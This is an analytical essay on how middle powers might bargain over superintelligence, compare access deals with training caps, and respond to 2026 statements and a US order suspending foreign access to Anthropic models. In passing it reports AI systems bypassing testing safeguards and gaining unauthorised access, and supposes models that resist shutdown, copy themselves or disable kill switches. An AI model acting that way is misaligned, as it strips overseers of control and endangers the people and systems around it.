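Forethought, a research organisation, has worked out what bargaining might look like if superintelligence is coming. It expects American companies to build superintelligence and thinks the US could end up producing nearly everything the world makes. Its plan has two stages, and success in either would be enough.

In the first stage, middle powers would exploit America's rivalry with China. The US cannot be sure of winning, so it needs its allies' chips, equipment and diplomatic support. Middle powers would supply these in exchange for frontier AI on the same commercial terms that American companies get, with comparable access for their armed forces. They would also host data centres, buy large stakes in AI companies, and build up the factories and robots that AI needs to affect the physical world. If the US refused, they would turn to China,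 because without an alternative they would have no leverage.

Access to frontier models might be enough to keep states without their own prosperous. The companies that develop a general-purpose technology often capture only a small share of its value, and most of the factories, skilled workers and customers that AI depends on are outside the US. But this argument assumes that several AI companies keep competing on price. A single dominant company, or a government that decided who could buy, might keep much more of the value.

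The threat to turn to China is the weakest part of this stage. Taiwan could hardly make such a threat, and South Korea relies on American troops. A Dutch threat would be more believable, but Brookings notes that American export rules already cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign firms build with American technology.

If the US still seemed to be heading for total dominance, Forethought proposes that middle powers first demand a pause or slowdown. It expects the US to resist, because the US would give up a lot by pausing if the risk of losing control of AI looked low. It also regards a pause as only a stopgap. The second stage of the plan therefore adds a demand that the US build its superintelligence to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The US could still outgrow every other country under these terms.

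Forethought argues, optimistically, that the US would give up very little by doing this. Americans could become as rich as they liked, and most don't want to conquer Europe. In return, other nations would cooperate economically and would have no reason to attack American data centres.

### Whether anyone could check or enforce the promise

Even if French inspectors watched an American company train a superintelligence and confirmed that it would refuse to attack France, the US government could later retrain it, switch it off or build another one without the refusal. Watching the training would therefore prove very little. Forethought recognises this and compares the inspectors' task to working out "who would win this civil war" between the system and the people trying to overrule it.

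A binding promise would require Americans to give up the power to reverse it. The AI system would have to permanently resist its own government, which Forethought admits might seem insane to the US. It might also worry the other countries, since they would be asking for an AI that nobody could stop and relying on its developers to have given it exactly the right values. A government that fears loss of control should find that hard to accept, because a mistake in training could not be corrected.

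Forethought would enforce the access deal by putting kill switches in American data centres. If the US cut off its allies after building superintelligence, they could use the switches to destroy the computers running it. This has much the same problem as a British or French nuclear threat against a dangerous AI project. Using the switches would be an attack on a nuclear-armed superpower, so the US might not believe that anyone would do it. A superintelligent system might also find a way to disable the switches, or its owners could move the system to a data centre without one.

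The second stage of Forethought's plan asks the US for a larger concession than a training cap would, and it would be harder to verify. It is hard to imagine the US accepting foreign kill switches but refusing the foreign inspectors a cap would require. Those inspections would be difficult, but verifying the second stage would mean predicting who would win a struggle between a government and its own superintelligence, which is far harder.

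A modest version is more practical. Forethought wants middle powers to press now for the US to disclose the rules of behaviour built into the AI systems its government uses, and for powerful military AI to obey international law. Outsiders could check some of this. It would not bind a later American government, but it would give US allies some warning of a change.

### Dangers that access does not reduce

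Supporters of a cap reply that access does not make the AI system itself safer. Eva B, who presents a treaty proposal that builds on Amadori and colleagues' analysis, points out that allying with a superpower helps only if the superpower averts the risk of extinction from powerful AI. Suppose South Korea had a perfect contract for access to every American model. If one of those models escaped and attacked banks, the contract would not protect Korean banks, and they might be more exposed because they had built the model into their systems.

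Resilience would help somewhat more, since well-maintained software keeps out AI intruders as well as human ones. But good maintenance would probably fail against a system that found new flaws faster than people could fix them, and a cap on loss of control is meant to prevent systems like that.

Some access deals could even make the danger arrive sooner, because data centres in France or India would give American companies more computing power for training models as well as for serving customers. Forethought lists faster AI progress as a possible downside of its own plan, because governments that understand the stakes may join in developing AI.

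Both sides expect the middle powers' bargaining position to weaken. Leicht says that no bottleneck lasts forever, and Forethought warns that the longer these countries wait, the less they will be able to demand. Amadori and colleagues also expect the supply-chain states to lose influence, but want them to use it to secure a ban. An ally that bargains for access has to defend the deal whenever a new model comes out, each time from a weaker position. A cap would slow that decline by stopping the leader from pulling further ahead.

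An access deal would be useful next year even if China refuses to cooperate, but a cap achieves little until both superpowers accept it. A government that thinks they are unlikely to do so could sensibly put most of its effort into access. It could also ask for a cap first and settle for access if that is refused, as Forethought's discussion of a pause suggests.

### Where the two sides agree

The disagreement over what to limit is narrower than it looks. In Reed's interview, Leicht calls a ban on superintelligence too vague to put into practice. He sees more promise in banning closed loops of recursive self-improvement, which governments could hardly monitor with current oversight. Such loops are close to automated AI research, which people who fear superintelligence or loss of control also want to restrict.

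Both sides also value positions in the chip supply chain but would use them differently. Leicht proposes that middle powers threaten to divert Dutch machines or Korean memory if the US tries to stop an allied frontier model. Forethought proposes that they threaten to sell to China, and supporters of a ban have considered withholding supplies to stop the race. Brookings objects to all such threats because they would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It sees mutual dependence as a reason for each party to show restraint.

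A Dutch government could protect ASML from a foreign takeover or help it stay ahead of competitors without first settling this question. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals with about $10 million to award in autumn 2026, offers funding both to build such leverage and to use it to make AI safer. Its advisers include Leicht and Bengio. Leicht thinks that middle powers might one day influence how the superpowers develop AI, provided they first become strong by pursuing their own interests.

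## What these governments have asked for, and how the US and China have answered

In the autumn of 2026, leaders of some states without frontier models signed two joint statements. They asked companies to test their models, asked governments to share reports of accidents, and suggested a new international institution. They did not ask for a limit on training in either statement.

### The September call

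In mid-September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared AI companies with arms makers, arguing that the government would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. The week before, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had publicly warned about the speed of AI development. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports that Støre was in close contact with colleagues abroad.

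On 21 September, Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).

Reports differ on how many countries signed. The launch list has 22 names, including both Finland's president and its prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission, so it covers 20 countries and the Commission. The Finnish president's press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also counts 22 leaders from 20 countries. Other counts range from 21 countries to "more than 27" leaders. The call stayed open for signature, so the higher figures may include leaders who joined later.

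Eleven of the 20 countries are European. The others are Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. None is Latin American. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the US, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as the notable absentees. South Korea did not sign either, although the Netherlands, home of ASML, did.

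A government that did not sign is not necessarily indifferent. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that France used its presidency of the Council that month to convene the body's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The same week, British prime minister Andy Burnham said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

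### The danger the leaders had in mind

The leaders write that capable AI systems have recently bypassed testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. This fairly describes the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. They add that scientists and executives are warning that AI could develop faster than people can manage the risks. Their main principle is that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

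Loss of control is therefore the danger they describe most clearly. They don't mention criminals, biological weapons, superintelligence or the possibility that one country could use AI to dominate the rest. Their phrase "serious risks to safety and security" could include all of these, but it is too broad to show which capabilities to cap.

The only other worry they state explicitly is unequal access. They want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and would presumably want a cap to meet the same condition.

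The leaders may have been responding to the news more than ranking the dangers. Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) attributes the prominence of AI at that year's General Assembly to the incidents and to warnings from company insiders. Superintelligence has caused no known incident. If criminals had used AI to shut down hospitals across Europe that summer, the statement would probably have begun with misuse.

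### What they asked for

The leaders ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. Testing before release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test. The leaders address this request to the companies, so it is unclear who would make the testing mandatory.

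They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation. The incident reports may be the most useful of these to Kenya, whose president signed, because Kenya could learn from one that an American model had broken into someone's servers. But companies can only report incidents they notice, and Anthropic at first overlooked one of its own.

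The third request, the closest to a cap, is for UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. Suppose one threshold was the ability to copy itself to new servers and resist shutdown, and an American company found that its newest model could do this. The institution would call a meeting after the model already existed, whereas a training cap is supposed to stop the company before it has the model. The leaders don't set out what the meeting could require of the company, or what would happen if the US stayed away.

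Even so, a cap would need agreed thresholds and a trusted way to check compliance, and this institution could help supply both. Governments that hope for a cap in a few years would have good reason to sign, as would those that only want earlier warning.

The statement contains no limit on training, whether in operations, chips or time, and no call for a pause. Støre went a little further in the press release, saying that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them. The next day the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address to world leaders. Tying the pace to control is sensible, but somebody has to judge when people are losing control, and at present the companies do that themselves.

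### The civil-society reply

On 24 September, AI Safety Connect, The Future Society and the French centre CeSIA replied to the leaders' call with AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). The three organisations welcomed the call but thought it had left out something urgent. They urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, or automated AI research, until companies can do it safely.

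The argument is that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond, and that self-improving AI would widen the gap and make every other danger harder to handle. The leading companies acknowledge this risk, but each sets its own limit, measures its own progress towards it and judges the result. The three organisations want governments to base a common threshold on those limits, with independent verification. This is a practical place to start, because the companies could hardly object in principle to limits they had announced themselves.

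The reply is also firmer than the call. The leaders had asked UN members to explore an institution, while the three organisations ask governments to open negotiations now on thresholds and on an authority to verify them. Developers would have to show an independent authority that their most capable systems were safe, even systems they used only internally, so the rules would cover unreleased prototypes. Auditors would decide what to test and could publish what they found.

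These governments do not ask for a training cap either. A limit on automated research restricts what companies do with AI, regardless of how large their training runs are. A company could train an enormous model and still comply if people did the research, but it could break the limit without a large run if it used thousands of copies of an existing model to develop better algorithms. Inspectors would need to see how a laboratory used its chips as well as how many it had, which would be more intrusive than counting operations.

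The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had already urged companies to limit recursive self-improvement a week before the leaders published their call. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, repeats Türk's demand and asks governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future deal between the US and China. The institute's president, Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, also wants governments to license AI systems before development begins and to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets. Governments could bar these companies without American or Chinese consent, though they would lose access to the companies' models.

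### The Paris declaration

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, some by video. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is the host's text of the resulting declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain as the first six governments to sign. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

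OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed the declaration, though they had not signed the September call. Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The signatories name loss of control and misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. These standards would apply throughout a model's life, so in principle they would cover a prototype like the one in the Hugging Face breach.

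Developers promise to build mechanisms that can shut down the models they control, even during training. This is the only commitment in either statement that directly addresses training. But it leaves the developer to decide when to shut a model down, and the developer has to know that the model is doing harm. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI learned too late that its models were doing harm.

The declaration's passage on liability could matter more to countries without frontier developers. In it, governments recognise that their laws need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. If a runaway system disabled hospitals in Dhaka, clear rules might let the victims claim compensation from the developer. But the passage also says that clearer rules should give companies legal certainty, which a law capping their liability would also do. Brakel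 had warned governments in September not to build a "liability shield".

Much of the rest is cautious. Developers will support independent evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories see value in exploring whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. Stanciuc notes that they agreed on no shared risk limits, and reports CeSIA's criticism that the declaration lacks force. The Dutch and French versions call for urgent results on verification, but the Canadian version of the sentence omits "urgent". None of the versions explains who would verify what.

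| | September call | Civil-society reply | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Loss of control | Automated AI research | Misuse and loss of control |
| When safety checks apply | Before release | During internal use as well | Throughout a model's life |
| New international body | Explore creating one | Negotiate one now | No proposal |
| Capability thresholds | States meet when AI crosses one | Independent checks on a common one | None |
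| Limit on size of training runs | None | None | None |

Only five of the 20 countries behind the September call had signed the Paris declaration by 10 November. Britain, France and Japan signed it after staying out of the earlier call. They may have found the declaration easier to accept because it proposes no new institution and so was less likely to annoy Washington. Or they may have joined because France was the host and the companies were attending.

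### Governments that put access first

Many governments outside Europe and North America talk about access to AI at least as much as control of it. China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea focused on the risk that AI would deepen inequality. He promised a global AI hub that would bring together development banks, companies and universities to work on problems such as health and food security.

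President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil did want regulation, and told the Assembly that failing to regulate AI and the big technology companies would be "an unforgivable historical omission". He complained that a handful of companies were running an unethical race and bypassing the UN and its scientific panel, which is an objection to who holds power over AI. A cap could slow the race and still leave the same companies in charge, so Lula might support one only if Brazil had a say in running it.

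The signatures also suggest that a wider group of countries will sign statements about sharing AI than statements about controlling it. In February 2025, 58 countries endorsed a declaration on "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). The list of signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) includes Brazil, Chile, Mexico, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Rwanda and Senegal. None of these eight countries signed the September 2026 call at its launch.

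The AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026 attracted even more support. More than 80 countries, including the US and China, endorsed a declaration that relied on voluntary initiatives and emphasized spreading the benefits of AI.

These comparisons exaggerate the difference somewhat. A summit host has months to collect signatures, and Stubb and Støre probably had much less time. Kenya signed both the 2025 declaration and the September call, so a government can want access and control at once. But it makes sense for a poor country to put access before control. If its clinics have too few doctors, people may already be dying for lack of good AI, while a runaway system might never appear.

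The choice of forum also affects what governments say. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026, has a mandate limited to civilian AI. A government worried that an American or Chinese military might use AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage could not easily raise it there, so its silence would be little evidence that it was unconcerned.

### Washington's answer

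President Donald Trump responded the day after the September call, telling the General Assembly that the US "totally rejects" a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He promised to encourage the technology instead of restraining it, but said his government would watch it closely and try to keep the US lead safely. At the Security Council on 23 September, the US opposed new international governance structures while Britain backed global standards (Pandey (2026), in *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards*). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had rejected global governance of AI in similar terms in Delhi seven months earlier, so this looks like settled policy.

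Some of the companies that Trump was defending disagreed with him. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Security Council that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that rival countries had cooperated over powerful technologies before. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that badly managed AI could endanger humanity. According to Brakel, both also proposed that on-site inspectors test the safety of their systems.

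Yoshua Bengio, who addressed the same meeting, disputed the companies' claim that competition forces them to keep going. He said they had chosen to race and could choose to slow down. The companies' request for inspectors still weakens one American objection to a cap, that foreign governments want to impose burdens the industry could not bear.

Trump's rejection of a global scheme doesn't rule out American regulation or a deal with China alone. The US didn't sign the Paris declaration, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. A cap wouldn't strictly need a new institution. Nearly all frontier training happens in the US and China, so the two governments could agree on a limit and check each other. The states that had asked for an institution would then have no part in setting the limit.

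### Beijing's answer

China signed neither the September call nor the Paris declaration, but its stated position is more favorable to international rules than Washington's. *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (Reuters, in BNN Bloomberg, 2026) describes the two powers as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails or should be left largely to the market. China was also among the 58 countries that endorsed the 2025 declaration, while the US refused.

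China would prefer to set the guardrails itself. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. He warned that a few countries and companies could monopolise AI, and offered to share China's experience and products with other countries, especially developing ones. The offer is attractive to countries like Indonesia and Nigeria because many such governments ask for this kind of help first.

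It is much harder to tell whether China would accept a limit on training. A cap set near the size of today's largest training runs might suit Beijing, since it would stop American companies from pulling further ahead while Chinese ones caught up. A much lower limit, such as the one MIRI proposes, would stop DeepSeek and Moonshot from training larger models as well. China risks little by expressing general support for global rules as long as Washington refuses to negotiate them. Its response to a proposal that bound Chinese developers as tightly as American ones would be better evidence of what it would accept.

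### What the leaders' meetings could deliver

If the US won't accept a global scheme, an understanding between Trump and Xi Jinping is the most direct route to a limit. Xi arrived in the US for a state visit the same week as the UN debate. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published nine days earlier, explains that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for their meeting. According to its headline, readers shouldn't count on the two men to slow AI down, but shouldn't count them out either.

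On 28 September, Brakel still described a deal that included both countries as something for the future. Competition continued, and in mid-November, the same month as the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, the US and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*.

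At an earlier summit in Lima, in November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government wanted to hand that decision to a machine, so they gave up almost nothing by agreeing. They might find it similarly easy to promise never to build AI that nobody can control.

A limit on automated AI research would require far greater concessions. An American president would have to tell OpenAI to give up its plan for an automated researcher. The president would also need to be confident that Chinese laboratories had stopped, which is why Brakel wants governments to fund verification hardware before there is a deal.

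### What the signatures are worth

The governments that signed the September call gave up very little. None of the 20 countries has a developer that can train a frontier model, so the duties would fall mainly on companies elsewhere. Signing may have irritated Washington slightly, and it let leaders show worried voters that they were doing something. It is still some evidence of concern about loss of control. The issue also came up at the Security Council meeting and in the Paris declaration, with a different mix of governments each time, so the concern is probably genuine.

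The statement's lack of any request for a cap is harder to interpret. Twenty-two leaders had to agree on the wording, so the most cautious could veto anything ambitious. The UAE, for instance, wants to host huge data centres and needs American licences for the chips, so it would have had good reasons to reject a limit on training even if every other signatory had wanted one. Some governments may also have thought a cap was a bad idea, and others may never have considered it.

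Governments reveal more through what they fund and build, and those choices often show that they want more AI. Macron told the General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and language models, and that France intended to take part in the race to build frontier models. *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026) reports that Norway is preparing a new AI safety strategy, and its headline mentions both the country's wish to help control AI and the risk of ending up even further behind. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published three days after the Paris meeting, covers computing and defence as well as AI security and international governance.

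This only partly supports the view that these states care more about access than about a cap. Norway can buy computing power next year, but no amount of spending will get it a training cap while the US refuses to discuss one. A government that cared equally about both would still spend most of its money on access.

An offer that required the government to give something up would be more convincing. France could promise to hold Mistral to whatever limit it asked OpenAI to accept, and open Mistral's data centres to foreign inspectors. The UAE could refuse to host training runs above an agreed size. The European Commission could commit to keeping a model off the EU market if its developer refused to admit independent auditors. Neither the September call nor the Paris declaration binds a government to any such measure.

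## Whether a cap would prevent the exclusion of non-frontier states or make it permanent

The leaders who signed the September call wanted more oversight of AI without widening the gap in access between countries. Critics of a cap doubt that a treaty could achieve both. If governments froze training at a fixed size, a lead that might have lasted a few years would become permanent, because American companies would keep the models they had already built and a country that later tried to match them would be breaking international law.

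Supporters of a cap answer that non-frontier states will be excluded even without one, as the leading companies pull further ahead, their models become more dangerous to share, and the US government restricts who may use them. Winter-Levy and his co-authors expect restrictions to become more aggressive if progress speeds up, because security agencies will want to limit models with much greater cyber and military abilities.

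Critics mostly fear that a treaty would take away the right to build advanced AI. Supporters fear that Washington will cut off access to American AI, as most countries first experienced in June 2026.

### The American order of June 2026

Access was widening at the beginning of that month. Since April, about 50 organisations had used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a list of fourteen of these countries. All except India are high-income, and none is in Africa or Latin America.

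*US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (Rieger, 2026) reports that Canada's government gained access at about the same time. Anthropic had also offered a place to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, after European Commission officials flew to San Francisco to discuss terms. An ENISA source told Agence Europe that access had not yet been confirmed.

Anthropic then released Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, to the public. On 12 June, three days after Fable's launch, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

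The department's letter cited national security but gave no details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it believed officials were worried about a way to jailbreak Fable 5. It had seen a demonstration, which found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions two rival explanations. Anthropic may have angered the White House by sharing a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company, or the administration may have been continuing its quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of AI. Foreign governments had no part in the decision and no way to find out which explanation was right.

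British hospitals, banks and researchers that had built Fable 5 into their work lost it without warning (The Next Web, *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). Anthropic's older models kept working, and some early testers kept Mythos Preview. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names two of these testers, Cisco and Dragos, both of which are American.

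Accounts differ on whether ENISA already had access. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists the agency among the bodies that the order cut off. A week earlier, The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* had reported that ENISA had only been offered access, which fits what its source had said. So the EU probably lost an offer of access rather than a tool it was already using.

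### How governments reacted

After the U.S. cut access to AI models, the European Commission warned that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners. Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) quotes the Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, who called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and said the cut showed the need for technological sovereignty. President Macron called the American measure "strictly nationalist", according to Brasil 247's *Macron articula alternativa ao bloqueio de Trump a modelos de IA* (2026).

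Britain reportedly asked the White House for an exemption. A single anonymous source close to Trump told a newspaper that there was "zero chance" of one, and Britain received no public exemption. The EU also opened talks with Washington because Anthropic could not restore access by itself.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was the most conciliatory. He told reporters that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be making a mistake if they accepted the situation and failed to "build out and diversify" (Fortune, 2026). In a speech in Dublin, he said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*).

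These leaders wanted either dependable access to American AI or more AI of their own. At the G7 summit in mid-June they discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

### The order ended but the delays continued

On 26 June the US government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and institutions, all of them American (Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026)). Four days later it withdrew the order altogether, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned worldwide after 19 days. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on rules for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to bring back a licence requirement if circumstances changed (Reuters'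 *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026)).

Mythos 5 was slower to return. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that even after the order ended, only approved American organisations could use it at first. On 7 July the Commission published a cybersecurity plan that consisted mostly of recommendations and relied on negotiated access to American models (Euronews, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, 2026). ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after the first selected partners received it.

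By then the model was no longer Anthropic's latest. The company had launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and neither ENISA nor Britain's AI Security Institute got access. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic reportedly made that choice itself while giving similar American bodies access. A foreign company can therefore shut a state out, just as a foreign government can.

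### What a cap would have changed

The episode is good evidence that states can be excluded without a treaty. The order cut off America's closest allies overnight, and they had no means of appeal. It is weaker evidence that exclusion will last, because the government reversed itself within three weeks, partly because the order had cut off Americans too. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026) describes a volatile policy with competing aims, not a settled plan to keep the best AI at home. With policy this changeable, the government could just as easily cut off foreigners again.

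The US could still have issued the order under a treaty banning superintelligence, because Mythos 5 would have remained legal. Froman, writing while the order was in force, mentions Andrea Miotti's proposal for such a ban as a "rather draconian" solution, on the grounds that nobody need worry about access to models that are illegal to build.

A cap would, however, have changed the consequences of the delay. By the time ENISA received Mythos 5, a better version existed, and if that pattern continues, Europe will always be defending itself with the previous model. If a cap stopped the frontier from advancing, a three-month delay would happen only once. Open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, so an excluded country could soon have an open model as good as the one it had lost access to, provided the treaty set the cap high enough for somebody to train it.

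### A worked comparison

A government could weigh the two risks by comparing the outcomes it expects with and without a cap. The numbers below are illustrative and use arbitrary units, where 100 is the gain from full access to the best AI.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a | Chance of keeping access to the best AI without a cap | Varies |
| B | Gain with access | 100 |
| D | Harm from exclusion | 60 |
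| L | Loss in a catastrophe | 1,000 |
| b | Gain from the AI that a cap permits | 20 |
| p | Chance of catastrophe without a cap | 0.05 |
| q | Chance of catastrophe with a cap | 0.01 |

Without a cap, the state avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − p. It then either gains B or suffers D, depending on whether it keeps its access. Its expected result is

(1 − p)(aB − (1 − a)D) − pL

With a cap, it gets the smaller gain b and faces the smaller chance of catastrophe:

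(1 − q)b − qL

With the values in the table, the first expression comes to 152a − 107 and the second to 9.8, so the cap is better if a is below about 0.77. A government should prefer the cap if it puts its chance of keeping access at 70%, but not if it puts it at 90%.

Suppose instead that catastrophe is 1% likely with or without the cap. The cap is still the better choice if a is below 0.5. When a is 0.5, the gamble between 100 and −60 is worth 20 on average, the same as the certain gain under the cap, and when a is lower, the gamble is worth less. This is the strongest form of the supporters' claim about exclusion, since it applies even to a government that doesn't think a cap would make anyone safer.

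The comparison also helps explain why states that agree about the danger might disagree about a cap. If q stays at 1%, a state with an even chance of keeping access should want the cap as soon as it puts p above 1%. A trusted ally with a 90% chance should want it only if it puts p above about 6.8%, and a state certain of its access only above 8.2%. On these numbers, Britain would need to consider AI considerably more dangerous than Peru would before supporting the same treaty.

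A country's chance of keeping access for as long as it matters is more important than whether it has access now, though governments tend to ask about the present. If each year were independent, a country with a 95% chance of having access in any one year would have only about a 60% chance of keeping it for ten years in a row.

The model assumes that a state under a cap can always use the AI the cap permits, but in June the US withdrew models that most proposed caps on superintelligence would have allowed. If the state had an 80% chance of gaining 20 and a 20% chance of losing 30, it would be better off with the cap only when a was below about 0.70. The model also assumes that nobody cheats, leaves out the cost of inspections, and treats a catastrophe as equally bad whether or not the state has AI to defend itself with.

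The values of b and D are the easiest to dispute. Leicht, who thinks a large growth gap would be existential for Europe, would probably choose a much larger B and D. Doubling both lowers the first break-even point from 0.77 to about 0.57, so he would need less confidence in access to reject a cap. The larger stakes favour the gamble here because a cap that limits the gain to 20 would give up much more.

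The model also has no term for the cap's level, although the level affects both b and q. A strict cap might make catastrophe less likely, but it would leave less AI to use and stop more countries from building their own.

### Which developers each level would stop

Most developers outside the US and China don't publish the number of operations in their training runs, but many publish enough to estimate it. A common rule is

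operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads in training. LG of South Korea trained EXAONE 4.0, a model with 32 billion parameters, on 14 trillion tokens, which gives about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The rule gives similar totals for Falcon 180B, from a government-backed institute in Abu Dhabi, and for Apertus, from a group of Swiss public institutions.

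Cohere has not disclosed how many tokens it used to train Command A, its 2025 model with 111 billion parameters. If it used between 10 and 40 trillion, a common range for models of that year, training took between 0.7 and 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. Crossing California's threshold of 10²⁶ would have required about 150 trillion tokens. Schwab and colleagues also place Cohere below the threshold, along with Mistral.

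| Model and country | Estimated operations | Cap at 10²⁴ | Cap at 10²⁵ | Cap at 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.0, South Korea | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | Banned | Legal | Legal |
| Falcon 180B, UAE | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | Banned | Legal | Legal |
| Apertus 70B, Switzerland | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Banned | Legal | Legal |
| Command A, Canada | 0.7–2.7 × 10²⁵ | Banned | Uncertain | Legal |
| Mistral Large 4, France | 2–4 × 10²⁵ | Banned | Banned | Legal |

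Falcon dates from 2023, and EXAONE 4.0, Apertus and Command A from 2025, so their developers may have trained larger models since. The estimates are also rough, and for the older models they cover only the first stage of training. But the pattern would hold even if most of the estimates were off by 50%.

Because Mistral Large 4 is already a strong cyber model, a cap against misuse would have to be around 10²⁵ FLOP or lower. It would stop France's best developer and perhaps Canada's, while American companies kept using far larger models they had trained before the treaty. MIRI's draft, which sets a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to prevent superintelligence, would also allow this. In both cases, the critics are right that the date of the treaty would decide which countries had advanced AI, and that a country that started late could never legally catch up.

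A cap set near today's largest training runs would work differently, because it would stop the leaders first. Suppose the limit were 10²⁷ operations and Mistral, starting from 3 × 10²⁵, tripled its training computation every year. The treaty would not restrict Mistral until it reached the limit, a little over three years later. American companies could not exceed the limit in the meantime, so France would, on paper, be closing the gap with the United States.

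But if better algorithms continued to cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, the treaty would have to lower the limit at the same rate. Mistral would then reach the limit after about 19 months. If its algorithms were as good as everyone else's, it could by then train a model as capable as the largest legal one today, so the limit would stop it only once it had caught up.

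Permission to train a model does not give a state the means to do it. Mistral would need tens of times more computing than it used for Large 4, along with chips that the US could refuse to license. South Korea or Canada might manage that with public money, but Kenya or Chad could not. A high cap would take away nothing that countries like Kenya and Chad could use, but it would not bring them into the industry either.

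### The precedent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

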